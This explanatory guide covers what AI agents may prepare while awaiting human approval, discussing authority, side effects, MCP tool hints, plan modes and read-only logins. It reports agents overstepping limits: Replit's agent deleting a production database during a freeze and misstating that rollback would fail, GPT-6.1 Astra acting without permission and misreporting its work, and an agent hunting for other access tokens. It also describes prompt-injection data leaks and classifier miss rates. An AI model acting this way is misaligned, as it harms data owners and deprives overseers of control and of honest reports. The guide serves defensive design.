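# What AI agents may prepare while they wait for human approval

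## What an agent can do before it is authorised to act

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a program that does one kind of job for the model, such as querying a database, fetching a web page or sending an email, and a tool call is the message the model writes to run it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop as a repeated cycle of planning, acting and observing the outcome. It uses "planning" to mean only that the model produces output that readers would associate with planning if a person had written it. The software around the model, known as the harness, converts that output into commands and passes the results back to the model.

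Developers can also build human gates into the harness, where execution halts until a named person approves, changes or refuses the agent's proposed action. Reid and colleagues call these approval checkpoints and note that they govern an agent's autonomy, the degree to which it can decide on actions and carry them out independently. Gates make most sense before steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting records, releasing code or paying someone. The approver may be in a meeting or asleep, so the agent often has to wait, and somebody has to decide what it may do in the meantime.

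In a hypothetical example, an employee asks an agent to remove every account that nobody has used for 24 months from a company's database of 2,400,000 customer accounts. The agent has read access to the database, runs a query, and finds 41,200 matching accounts, about 1.7 per cent of the total. Under the company's rules, deleting customer records needs the approval of the data owner, the manager responsible for that database. She has not yet heard of the request. So far the agent has changed nothing, and it has no authority to take the obvious next step of deleting the accounts.

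### Access and authority

An agent has access if its credentials technically let it perform an action, and authority if someone entitled to give permission has permitted that action. In the example the two happen to match, since the database would reject a delete command from a read-only login. If an administrator, to save time, had given the agent a login that can also delete, the command would go through, but the agent's authority would not change. An agent can also have authority without access. If the data owner approves the deletion while the login remains read-only, somebody must either change the login to allow deletion or run the deletion for the agent.

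An agent's authority also depends on circumstances that its login permissions don't cover. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French press report on the rules OpenAI sets for its models, describes an agent with standing permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000. One month the supplier's bank details change. The amount is still under the limit and the payment would still go through, but the agent must stop, because invoice fraud often starts with a change of bank details and the permission assumed the usual payee. The article also gives an example of a vague instruction, in which a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline turns out to make exceptions only for bereaved travellers. "By any means" does not authorise the model to invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and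 ask whether the user will pay the fee.

An agent also has to consider who an instruction comes from. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document that sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by source and by default gives no authority to text returned by a tool. In one of its examples, a user asks the model to apply the security procedures on a company wiki, which include directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give administrator rights to outside accounts. The model is supposed to check with the user. Likewise, if the agent in the customer database came across a comment field reading "fine to purge", the comment would only be data, and the agent would still need the data owner's approval.

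### Stopping, going ahead, or preparing

An agent that lacks authority for its next step can stop and ask. It can go ahead anyway. Or it can ask and meanwhile carry on with preparation work, meaning steps that have no side effects beyond its authority. (A side effect is any consequence outside the agent's own working notes, such as changed data, disclosed information or money spent.)

Stopping keeps the database safe but makes things harder for people. If the request goes out on Friday evening, the agent may sit idle until Monday. Worse, the data owner then opens a message that amounts to "may I delete 41,200 accounts?" It doesn't tell her whether any of these customers have money on account, whether there is a legal reason to keep some of the records, or whether anyone could restore them. She can find the answers herself or approve on trust. Asking too often causes a different problem. OpenAI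 warns in the Model Spec that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train users to confirm everything automatically.

There is a real argument for going ahead, since the employee did ask for the accounts to be removed, the data owner would quite possibly have agreed, and an agent that is usually right will usually save everyone time. But when the agent is wrong, whoever bears the loss has had no chance to object. The agent's confidence is poor evidence that it is right in a given case, because a model that has misunderstood its task can be just as confident. A far more serious instance of an agent overstepping occurred in OpenAI's own testing. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* cites the company's disclosure that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and treats the case as a sign that advanced models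 can bypass safeguards while pursuing their assigned goals.

An agent that asks for approval and prepares while it waits can recover much of the idle time. Before Monday the agent could look for open orders among the 41,200 accounts, write the deletion script without running it, and work out how the company would restore an account if the customer complained. If the data owner refuses, some of this work is wasted. The deletion script would be worth little, but the list of accounts with open orders may be the reason she refused, in which case it was useful to her decision.

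Timing is harder to get right. If an agent prepares for six hours before it asks, it delays the decision by six hours, but if it asks at once, it may get its answer before the evidence exists. A reasonable compromise is to send the request immediately, state what evidence will follow and when, and let the data owner choose whether to wait for it. Preparation also uses computing resources and the reviewer's reading time, which is a reason to keep it in proportion to the stakes and do little for a request such as deleting one test account.

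### Older practice

Separating preparation from approval is older than language models. Accounts departments have long had one person enter a payment and another release it, so that a fraud or mistake has to get past two people. IT departments ask engineers to file a change request before they touch a live system. The request commonly includes a back-out plan for restoring the old state if the change goes wrong, which the engineer writes before the change is approved. Programmers similarly use dry-run options, which show what a command would do without doing it. For example, `make`, a long-established tool for building software, prints its commands instead of running them when the user adds `-n`.

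OpenAI's Model Spec compares its limits on autonomy to the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which a program gets only the permissions its job requires. It compares negotiating those limits to a consulting firm submitting a scope of work before starting.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires a model that acts on its own to have a scope of autonomy, an understanding shared with the user about how far the model may go. This requirement is part of the Spec's chain of command, which ranks whose instructions prevail. The scope settles which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must pause for clarification or approval. A product's design can fix the scope, as when a user switches on a coding tool's "auto-apply" setting, or the model can negotiate it. In one example,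 a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. The model first sends back its understanding of the job, including a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and waits for the user's approval.

OpenAI wants platforms to record the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for permitted tools, latest time, maximum cost and constraints on particular tools. Every scope needs a shutdown timer, and when it runs out the model must stop acting until someone confirms a new scope. Any helper agents work under the same scope, and an agent needs explicit authorisation to create them, even for preparation work.

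OpenAI requires the model to notify the user and seek approval before taking any step outside the scope, even one that seems to be in the user's best interest. The model cannot justify going ahead on the grounds that the user would have wanted it. As a result, it will sometimes stop to ask before a step that everybody would have welcomed.

The Model Spec treats preparation mainly as a set of precautions. Before irreversible steps, the model should try to limit the damage that would follow if its plan failed or the system shut down halfway. OpenAI suggests backing up the current state, completing successful dry-runs, documenting what the model has done and how to reverse it, and keeping the work legible to the people entitled to intervene. OpenAI presents these as precautions for actions already within the model's scope, not as work to do while waiting for approval, but most of them can be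 taken before the decision. A dry-run finished on Saturday can inform the data owner's decision on Monday, whereas one run just before execution protects only the execution. Backups need more care, since copying customer records may itself need permission.

In a worked example similar to the customer database case, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the good response, the model offers to list the newsletters before unsubscribing from any, and to archive the promotional emails so that the user can still recover them. In the bad response, it says "sure" and starts deleting. Only the listing is preparation, because it changes nothing. Archiving is a gentler action than deleting, but it still needs the user's agreement, which the model asks for in the good response.

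The Model Spec's 2025 rules leave a gap for companies. They let the original user or developer approve a wider scope, but the data owner in the example may be neither. The agent has to respect her veto only if the developer has written the approval rule into the agent's instructions or built it into the harness, or if the agent can recognise from context that the employee has no authority to waive the rule.

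OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The scope rule remains, and Clubic reports the same London trip with the same two limits and the same ban on crossing them for the user's benefit. A new note matters a good deal for agents awaiting approval. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary of 3 November 2026, the model should not get round a restriction through delegation or indirect action. An agent without permission to delete accounts therefore should not schedule a job that deletes them overnight, or persuade another agent to delete them.

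The new version also loosens the rule on controlling side effects. This used to be a root-level principle, which no user or developer could override, and is now a user-level principle, which a user can override explicitly. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that clearer guidance on authorisation came with the change. thezvi regrets the demotion but passes on an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. This is plausible, because users could already say which side effects they accepted when they agreed the scope. For the customer database, the change means at most that the employee could tell the agent to skip some precautions, but the employee would still not be the data owner.

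### Anthropic's guidance for Claude

Anthropic relies less on procedure. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values Anthropic intends for its Claude models and plays a part in their training, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but accept that rules make most sense where errors would be so serious that predictability becomes critical. The bulk deletion of customer records looks like such a case, so even on Anthropic's approach a company has good grounds for always requiring human approval for it.

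Claude's constitution makes two demands that can conflict while an agent waits for approval. The stronger is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, which includes people telling it to stop a given action. Under the constitution, this takes priority over Claude's other ethical principles and should hold even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, though it does not mean blind obedience. The second demand is that Claude should never treat unhelpfulness as "trivially" safe, and should recognise that the risks of excessive caution are as real as those of harm. An agent that acts without the data owner's approval fails the first demand, while one that sits idle all weekend when it could have been checking for open orders does poorly on the second. Preparation is the obvious way to meet both, provided it leaves the data owner's decision open.

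Models may not fully follow such documents. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually written for behaviour zero to three months ahead, and acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the wrong thing. It can never cover every situation, and a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. A company that wants the 41,200 accounts to still exist on Monday therefore has reason to keep the agent's login read-only, whatever the developer has asked of the model.

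## Telling harmless preparation from action

A read-only login stops the agent from deleting accounts, but it doesn't prevent every side effect. The agent could still paste a customer's name into a web search, or run a query so heavy that the company's checkout page slows down. Someone has to judge each step by its effects, which a command's name doesn't reliably indicate.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists a broad range of side effects. They include spending money, sending emails, deleting files and modifying external documents, as well as web GET requests (the ordinary way of fetching a page) that contain sensitive user data. The list also includes expanding permissions to systems or data and delegating to a sub-agent, a helper agent whose steps may have side effects of their own. The last entry is generating any text, since this may technically consume the user's time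 and money.

Taken literally, that last entry would rule out preparation, because an agent can't plan without generating text. A workable test has to tolerate some spending. Four questions cover the list:

- Does the step change anything that other people or systems rely on?
- Does it disclose anything to someone not already entitled to see it?
- Does it spend more money, time or computing capacity than someone has allowed?
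- Does it widen the agent's own authority, or what its access lets it do?

These questions are a summary and don't come from an official standard. A step is preparation only if all four answers are no, and "don't know" counts as yes. A yes means the agent needs permission, not that the step is wrong. The user may already have given that permission, for instance by allowing helper agents when agreeing on the scope of the job.

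Whether a step is harmless preparation often depends on details outside the command. Suppose an agent writes a script to delete accounts while it waits for approval. Saving the script in the agent's own working folder changes nothing for anyone else. But if the agent saves it in a folder where a scheduler runs every file each night, the scheduler may delete the accounts by morning, using its own login.

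An agent can also seek more access just by reading files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking anyone, searched configuration files for other access tokens. The searches only read files, but the tokens might have been meant for a different task, and using one would have given the agent access nobody meant it to have.

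A step can do harm even when its purpose is to gather information. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited for a reply until the run ended after 22 minutes. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Nobody restored the account's name. The share of harmless steps in a run is therefore a poor measure of whether the run was harmless.

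### What "safe" means on the web

Programmers have long labelled operations by their effects. In HTTP, the protocol for exchanging data with web servers, every request has a method, such as GET, POST or DELETE, that identifies the kind of request. *GET*, a section of the HTTP standard RFC 9110 (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), describes GET as the primary mechanism of information retrieval. The standard classes a method as safe if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that the sender neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe in this sense, but POST and DELETE are not.

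The "safe" label on a request describes what the sender wants, but the server may still do something else. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, notes that servers can write logs or keep statistics when they answer a safe request. The HTTP standard gives the example of a click on an advert, which is a safe request and often charges the advertiser's account. Under the standard, the sender is not accountable for effects it didn't ask for. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but it's less useful to an agent deciding what to do before approval, because the advertiser is charged regardless of who is to blame.

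Some websites also break the rule, and may delete a page whenever anyone opens an address ending in "?do=delete". The standard requires the site's owner to block such actions for safe methods, because search engines and other programs that follow every link would otherwise trigger them. An agent browsing an old administration site could likewise deactivate a customer just by opening the "deactivate" link beside the customer's name.

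Idempotence is a related label, but an idempotent operation can still do harm. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same intended effect as doing it once. As MDN notes, DELETE is idempotent but unsafe. Deleting the 41,200 accounts twice would leave the database in the same state as deleting them once. This matters when deciding whether to retry after a network failure, but not when deciding whether to delete the accounts at all.

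### Hints attached to agents' tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting tools to agents. A program called a server offers the tools, and the agent's harness (the client, in MCP's vocabulary) calls them. Since March 2025 the author of a tool has been able to attach four hints about its behaviour, which Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a blog post together with the values that apply when the author leaves them out:

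| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something rather than only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True |

A harness that follows the defaults must assume that a tool without hints may modify and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Many servers ship without hints, and harnesses vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

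The hints only partly match the four questions. The read-only hint covers changes. The open-world hint is relevant to disclosure, but it shows only that a tool interacts with outside systems, not whether the agent is about to send them a customer's name. No hint covers cost or the agent's own authority. Developers could also overestimate the safety of a tool marked as non-destructive. The Model Context Protocol documentation defines such a tool as one that performs only additive updates, but creating a new administrator account is an additive update.

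A single label also works poorly for a tool that can do many things. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 specification, includes an example tool, `execute_sql`, that runs any database statement the agent writes. That statement might count rows or delete them. The tool's author can't honestly mark it read-only, so a harness that relies on that label will ask for confirmation before every harmless count. Model Context Protocol has set up an interest group to consider, among other things, whether the protocol should have runtime annotations. There are also open proposals for labeling sensitive data, including one that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together after running MCP in their own products.

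The main weakness of hints is that the tool's author writes them and nothing in the protocol checks them against the tool's code. A malicious author can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a harness that skips confirmation for read-only tools will run it. Honest authors can also mislabel a tool by mistake, or forget to update the hint when a new version starts writing data. While the hints were under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag that can't be trusted.

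The specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so the harness's developer has to decide which servers to trust. A company can reasonably rely on the hints from a database server it wrote itself, but hints from a server downloaded from a stranger are at most a description. According to a Model Context Protocol post, most harnesses don't draw this distinction yet and instead trust any server the user has installed. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing (running the tool in an isolated environment) to anyone who needs a guarantee.

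### Reads and tests that have effects

OpenAI's Model Spec gives an example of a read that discloses private information. A user gives the model an income figure and a social security number, and asks about eligibility for a tax credit. The model finds a web page that recommends checking eligibility by opening a URL that contains both numbers. Opening it would be a GET request, which the HTTP standard classes as safe, but it would send the numbers to whoever runs the site. OpenAI wants the model to ignore the suggestion and look for a more legitimate source.

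An honest site can also expose the data. InfoQ (2026) notes that the filters in a GET request are part of the address and leak into access logs, where any engineer with access to the logs can see them. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), published by the HTTP standards body in June 2026, defines a request that is safe and idempotent but carries its content separately from the address, as a POST request does. That should keep search terms out of many logs, but the receiving site still gets them, so it doesn't help if the agent shouldn't be sending the data at all. To prevent leaks of this kind, MCP's specification recommends showing a tool's inputs to the user before the call, which is practical for a handful of calls but not for several hundred overnight.

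The HTTP standard expects reasonable use of a safe method to place no unusual burden on the server, and the same should hold for queries that only read a database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an ordinary read doesn't block other people from reading or updating rows, but it holds a light lock on the table until it finishes. If an engineer tries to add a column during the read, that change must wait, and new queries on the table wait behind it. A read that runs for an hour can therefore freeze an application without changing any records. A time limit on queries removes most of this risk.

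Some operations that look like reads also change data. A database query can call a stored function that deletes rows. If the function's owner has set it to run with the owner's permissions, even a read-only login may be able to trigger the deletion. An application can also record that someone has looked at a page. In the customer database, suppose the agent opened some of the inactive accounts through the company's website to see what they contained, and the site updated each account's "last used" date. The accounts would no longer count as inactive, and the agent would have spoiled the evidence for its own request. Querying the database directly avoids updating those dates.

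PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command shows how the database would carry out a statement, without running it. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the statement and reports the actual timings, so an agent that uses it to find out how long a deletion would take deletes the rows. PostgreSQL's manual suggests running it inside a transaction and then rolling the transaction back. This restores the rows, but other users can't update them while the transaction is open, and the rollback can't unsend a message that the deletion caused another system to send.

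Running a program's tests usually does nothing beyond checking the code if the tests use stand-ins for outside services. With live credentials, a test of the payment code can charge a card, and a test of the mailing code can write to real customers. Agents also misjudge which environment they are in. One cause of dangerous actions that Anthropic lists is an agent believing that a shared resource exists only for testing, and its log of past incidents includes attempts to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. OpenAI tells its models to act as if side effects will be real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when the setting looks like a simulation.

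A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into shared code. On GitHub, nobody can merge a draft pull request until its author marks it as ready, but opening one can notify people who follow the project and start the project's automated workflows. Some projects use those workflows to put a preview version of the software online. If the preview connects to live data, opening the draft deploys the change.

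### Common steps

The table below applies the four questions to thirteen common steps. Where the verdict is "depends", the agent should check the condition first and treat the step as action if it can't tell whether the condition is met.

| Step | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a few records with a query | Preparation | The agent may see those fields, and the query calls no function that writes |
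| Scanning a large table in a live database | Depends | A time limit protects other users, or the query runs on a reporting copy |
| Searching the web or opening a page | Depends | The address and search terms contain nothing private, and opening the page triggers nothing |
| Writing a plan or a script | Preparation | No other program will find the file and run it |
| Running `EXPLAIN` on a statement | Preparation | The `ANALYZE` option is off |
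| Running `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` on a deletion | Action | A planned rollback doesn't change the verdict, because of locks and effects elsewhere |
| Running a command's dry-run option | Depends | The command really leaves everything unchanged, which varies from tool to tool |
| Running a test suite | Depends | The tests use stand-ins and have no live credentials |
| Copying customer records | Action | The data owner can allow the copy and its location in advance |
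| Opening a draft pull request | Depends | It notifies only people who expect it, and no workflow deploys anything |
| Asking for approval | Preparation | The message goes only to people entitled to its contents |
| Starting a helper agent | Action | The agreed scope can allow it, and the helper must then pass the same four questions |
| Changing a permission, or using a login found along the way | Action | Only someone who controls that access can allow it |

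In the customer database example, most of the weekend's work is harmless preparation. The agent can count the open orders among the 41,200 accounts, provided it sets a time limit on the query or uses an existing reporting copy. It can write the deletion script in its own folder. It can look up how long the law requires companies to keep invoices, because the search terms needn't mention any customer. It can also message the data owner, though not in a company-wide chat channel if the message names customers.

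Several other steps are not harmless preparation. Emailing the customers to ask whether they still want their accounts would contact 41,200 people about a decision that nobody has made. Exporting the list to a shared drive would disclose it to everyone with access to the drive. Marking each account "pending deletion" could lock customers out if the login system rejects marked accounts, even though the mark may look like a simple note. The agent would need write access to add the mark. It could harmlessly ask an administrator for that access, but the administrator would have to decide whether to grant it.

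### How well models judge a step

A table can't list everything an agent might do, so developers have tried using a second model to judge steps as they come up. Anthropic has published results for one such system, the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides whether an action may go ahead without the user's approval. File reads, text searches and other tools on a fixed read-only list skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web fetches and the creation of sub-agents.

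The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter makes a yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter blocked. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tools' results, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

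Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocking a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Letting the action through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Letting the attempt through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

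The second stage cuts needless blocking from about 850 calls in 10,000 to about 40, but it also lets through more of the actions that matter. The 17 per cent is about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent, even if the 52 were a random sample. They came instead from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also built the system it was testing. It does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and deleting customer records seems to belong in that category.

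In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared code, but had mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request) hasn't agreed to a forced overwrite. This suggests that detecting an effect is easier for models than working out whether someone has authorised it. A classifier could likewise mistake the employee's request to remove inactive accounts for permission, which has to come from the data owner. It's therefore safer to use a classifier only to detect effects, and to have the gate check for consent.

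Each score combines recognising a side effect with interpreting consent, so these figures don't isolate how well a model judges side effects. They also don't measure how well it tells reversible steps from irreversible ones. Wang and colleagues didn't test either skill, but their results are a reason not to let an agent be the only judge of its own steps. They used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contained only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents in general overlook such evidence.

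### Fixed lists and context

One objection to any table of this kind is that effects depend on context. According to Model Context Protocol, whose own hints have the same limit, a tool for searching emails isn't safe or dangerous in itself, because its risk depends on what other tools the agent has. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls the most worrying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way of communicating with the outside. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or an email can trick an agent with all three into reading private data and sending it out. Researchers have demonstrated the attack with a malicious event description, a tool for running code and a calendar tool, even though almost any list would class reading a calendar as harmless.

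A list of harmless steps needn't be complete if every step missing from it goes to a person for approval, since an omission then takes only a few minutes of that person's time. But if the list is of dangerous steps, the agent can take any step missing from it without approval. Anthropic's auto mode relies partly on this kind of list. When a user switches the mode on, Claude Code drops any earlier permission rule known to let the agent run arbitrary code, and Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete.

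If an agent sends every unfamiliar step to a person, that person may start confirming everything automatically, as OpenAI worries users will. The data owner can reduce the number of requests by adding steps to the harmless list as they come up, with their conditions. For example, an agent that keeps asking to count open orders could get standing permission for that query with a time limit.

Defaulting to the gate does not, however, catch familiar steps that become harmful in combination. Reading customer records and searching the web may both be on the harmless list, but together they make a leak possible. The harness therefore needs a rule that covers the whole session. One rule that Model Context Protocol suggests is to block tools that reach the outside world once a session has accessed private data. This rule is crude, because the agent in the example has already queried the customer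 table, so even its search for the legal retention period would have to wait for a person. The alternative is for the employee to run the search or authorise a separate agent that has never seen the records to do it.

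## Keeping the agent from acting before approval

To keep the agent from taking steps before they are approved, a company can tell it to wait, remove the tools that make changes, give it a read-only login, or confine it to an isolated copy with a restricted network. These measures are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and a company can use several at once. In the customer database example, they determine what happens to the 41,200 accounts over the weekend if the agent misjudges a step.

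### An instruction to wait

The simplest layer is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "don't delete anything until the data owner approves". An instruction can cover situations that no permission setting describes, such as a supplier whose bank details have suddenly changed. But it blocks nothing by itself, so if the model overlooks or misreads it, every tool and login still works.

A well-known failure of this kind happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit, a platform for building and running software. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing on the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, along with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent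 Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent had also disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked at empty query results and run unauthorised commands. That is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can give a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* attributes the agent's error about the rollback partly to its lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

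In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Masad as saying the change would "prevent this categorically". Replit also improved its rollback system and promised a planning-only mode, which Tessl, a vendor of AI coding tools, later reported was available. An agent that ignores a freeze can still ruin the development data, but the live records are in a different database.

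Models have become much more capable since then, but not necessarily better at staying within their authority. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. A company therefore can't rely on an agent's report that it waited, and should check the logs of the systems the agent used.

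The press reports don't give the rate at which Astra overstepped, but OpenAI gave up a planned launch partly because of the problem. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off that may help explain it. The model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Training an agent to work past obstacles could also make it ignore an instruction to wait. The UK's AI Security Institute saw a related failure in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes kept attacking simulated targets that its instructions had explicitly ruled out, though the testers had turned off OpenAI's standard safeguards.

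An instruction can also get lost during compaction, when the harness shortens older messages because the session has grown too long for the model to process at once. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier blocks actions that cross a boundary the user has stated, such as "don't push", but it looks for that boundary in the conversation each time it checks an action. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message containing the boundary, and recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

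### Removing the tools that write

A deny rule is a setting in the harness that refuses calls to a given tool. The developer decides which tools the agent may use, and the harness blocks the rest regardless of how the model interprets its instructions. Without a tool for sending email, for example, the model can draft a message but cannot send it directly. The weak point is any remaining tool that can do many different things, most commonly the shell, the command line from which an agent can start almost any program on the computer.

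Developers can also mistake a list of approved tools for a complete list of what the agent can use. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the `allowed_tools` setting only approves tools in advance. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that an agent with only `Read` on the list can still run shell commands and edit files in `bypassPermissions`, a mode that skips permission prompts. To make the list exclusive, the developer has to combine it with `dontAsk`, a mode that refuses anything not approved in advance. Deny rules apply in every mode, including `bypassPermissions`.

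A rule against a particular command is weaker than a rule against a whole tool. One sample configuration from Anthropic denies shell commands that begin with `curl`, a program for fetching web pages. But if the agent can run Python, it can fetch the same page with a few lines of code. Denying the shell altogether blocks both methods, but the agent also loses hundreds of harmless commands.

### Four plan modes compared

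Many coding products offer a plan mode, which limits the agent to reading and planning until the user approves a plan. The limits differ considerably between products. The table below compares the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI (*Plan Mode*), the coding assistant Continue (*What is Plan mode?*), and Cortex Code, an agent from the data company Snowflake (*Agent mode and Plan mode*).

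| Product | Tools allowed while planning | Shell commands | Where the plan is written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reading files, exploring through the shell, asking the user questions, writing the plan | Yes; the checks depend on the session | `~/.claude/plans` by default |
| Gemini CLI | `read_file`, `list_directory`, `glob`, `grep_search`, `google_web_search`, `get_internal_docs`, `ask_user`, `activate_skill`, the helper agents `codebase_investigator` and `cli_help`, `list_mcp_resources` and `read_mcp_resource`; `web_fetch` and read-only MCP tools after confirmation; `write_file` and `replace` for plan files only | None by default, but users can add some | `~/.gemini/tmp/<project>/<session-id>/plans/` by default |
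| Continue | Reading and searching files, viewing the project's structure and diffs, fetching web content, all MCP tools | None | No file specified |
| Cortex Code | Reading and searching files, `SELECT`, `SHOW` and `DESCRIBE` queries, web search, fetching documentation, asking questions, read-only research agents, creating the plan | Read-only ones, such as `ls`, `git status`, `git log` and `find` | A card in the chat and a file in `.snowflake/cortex/plans/` |

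Claude Code's plan mode has the most complicated rules for shell commands. If auto mode is available, its classifier reviews commands during planning by default, and those it approves run without a prompt. Otherwise, the user has to approve any command outside a built-in read-only set. Plan mode isn't strictly read-only when the classifier reviews commands, because auto mode's default rules allow some commands that write, such as installing the packages a project lists as requirements. The classifier may let such a command through, so the only remaining safeguard may be the agent's instruction to plan without making changes.

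Plan mode also has an exception that users could easily miss. In an interactive terminal session where bypass permissions are available, even if the user hasn't switched them on, plan mode is little more than an instruction to the agent. Claude Code doesn't block edits during planning, and most shell commands run without a classifier check or a permission prompt.

In March, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) announced a read-only mode in which the only files the agent can modify are its own plans. Users can loosen this restriction without meaning to, because any custom rule that doesn't specify a mode also applies during planning. For example, a general rule that allows a shell command for everyday work also allows it in plan mode.

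Unattended runs are a bigger problem. When no user is present, Gemini CLI automatically approves the agent's request to leave plan mode, then switches to YOLO mode, which carries out the steps without asking. An employee who starts an overnight script in plan mode could come back to a finished change that nobody approved. For these runs, human approval has to be enforced elsewhere, such as through the permissions of the agent's login.

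In plan mode, Continue blocks file edits and terminal commands but allows all MCP tools, including any that can write data. An MCP tool runs on its own server, so removing Continue's editing tools doesn't limit it. Suppose the company has connected a database server that offers `execute_sql`, which runs any database statement, and has given that server a login with permission to delete records. The agent couldn't change a text file in plan mode, but it could use `execute_sql` to delete 41,200 accounts unless another setting made the user confirm the call.

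Google's rules are stricter, since they allow only read-only MCP tools and require confirmation by default. However, Google's documentation includes a sample rule that approves every tool marked with `readOnlyHint`, from any server, so a user who copies it relies on every server's unchecked labels.

Cortex Code extends the read-only limit to database statements, so an agent in plan mode can count rows but can't delete them. Snowflake gives `find` as an example of a read-only shell command. It normally lists files, but with the `-delete` option it deletes them, so a harness that allows commands by name also has to check their options. Cortex Code saves the plan in the user's workspace, so if the plan names customers, the user should take care not to commit it to shared code.

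### Credentials that can only read

An administrator can create a login that can only read certain tables, and give the agent and its tools no other login. The database then rejects any deletion, whichever tool sends it. This also closes the gap in Continue's plan mode, as long as the MCP server uses the read-only login too.

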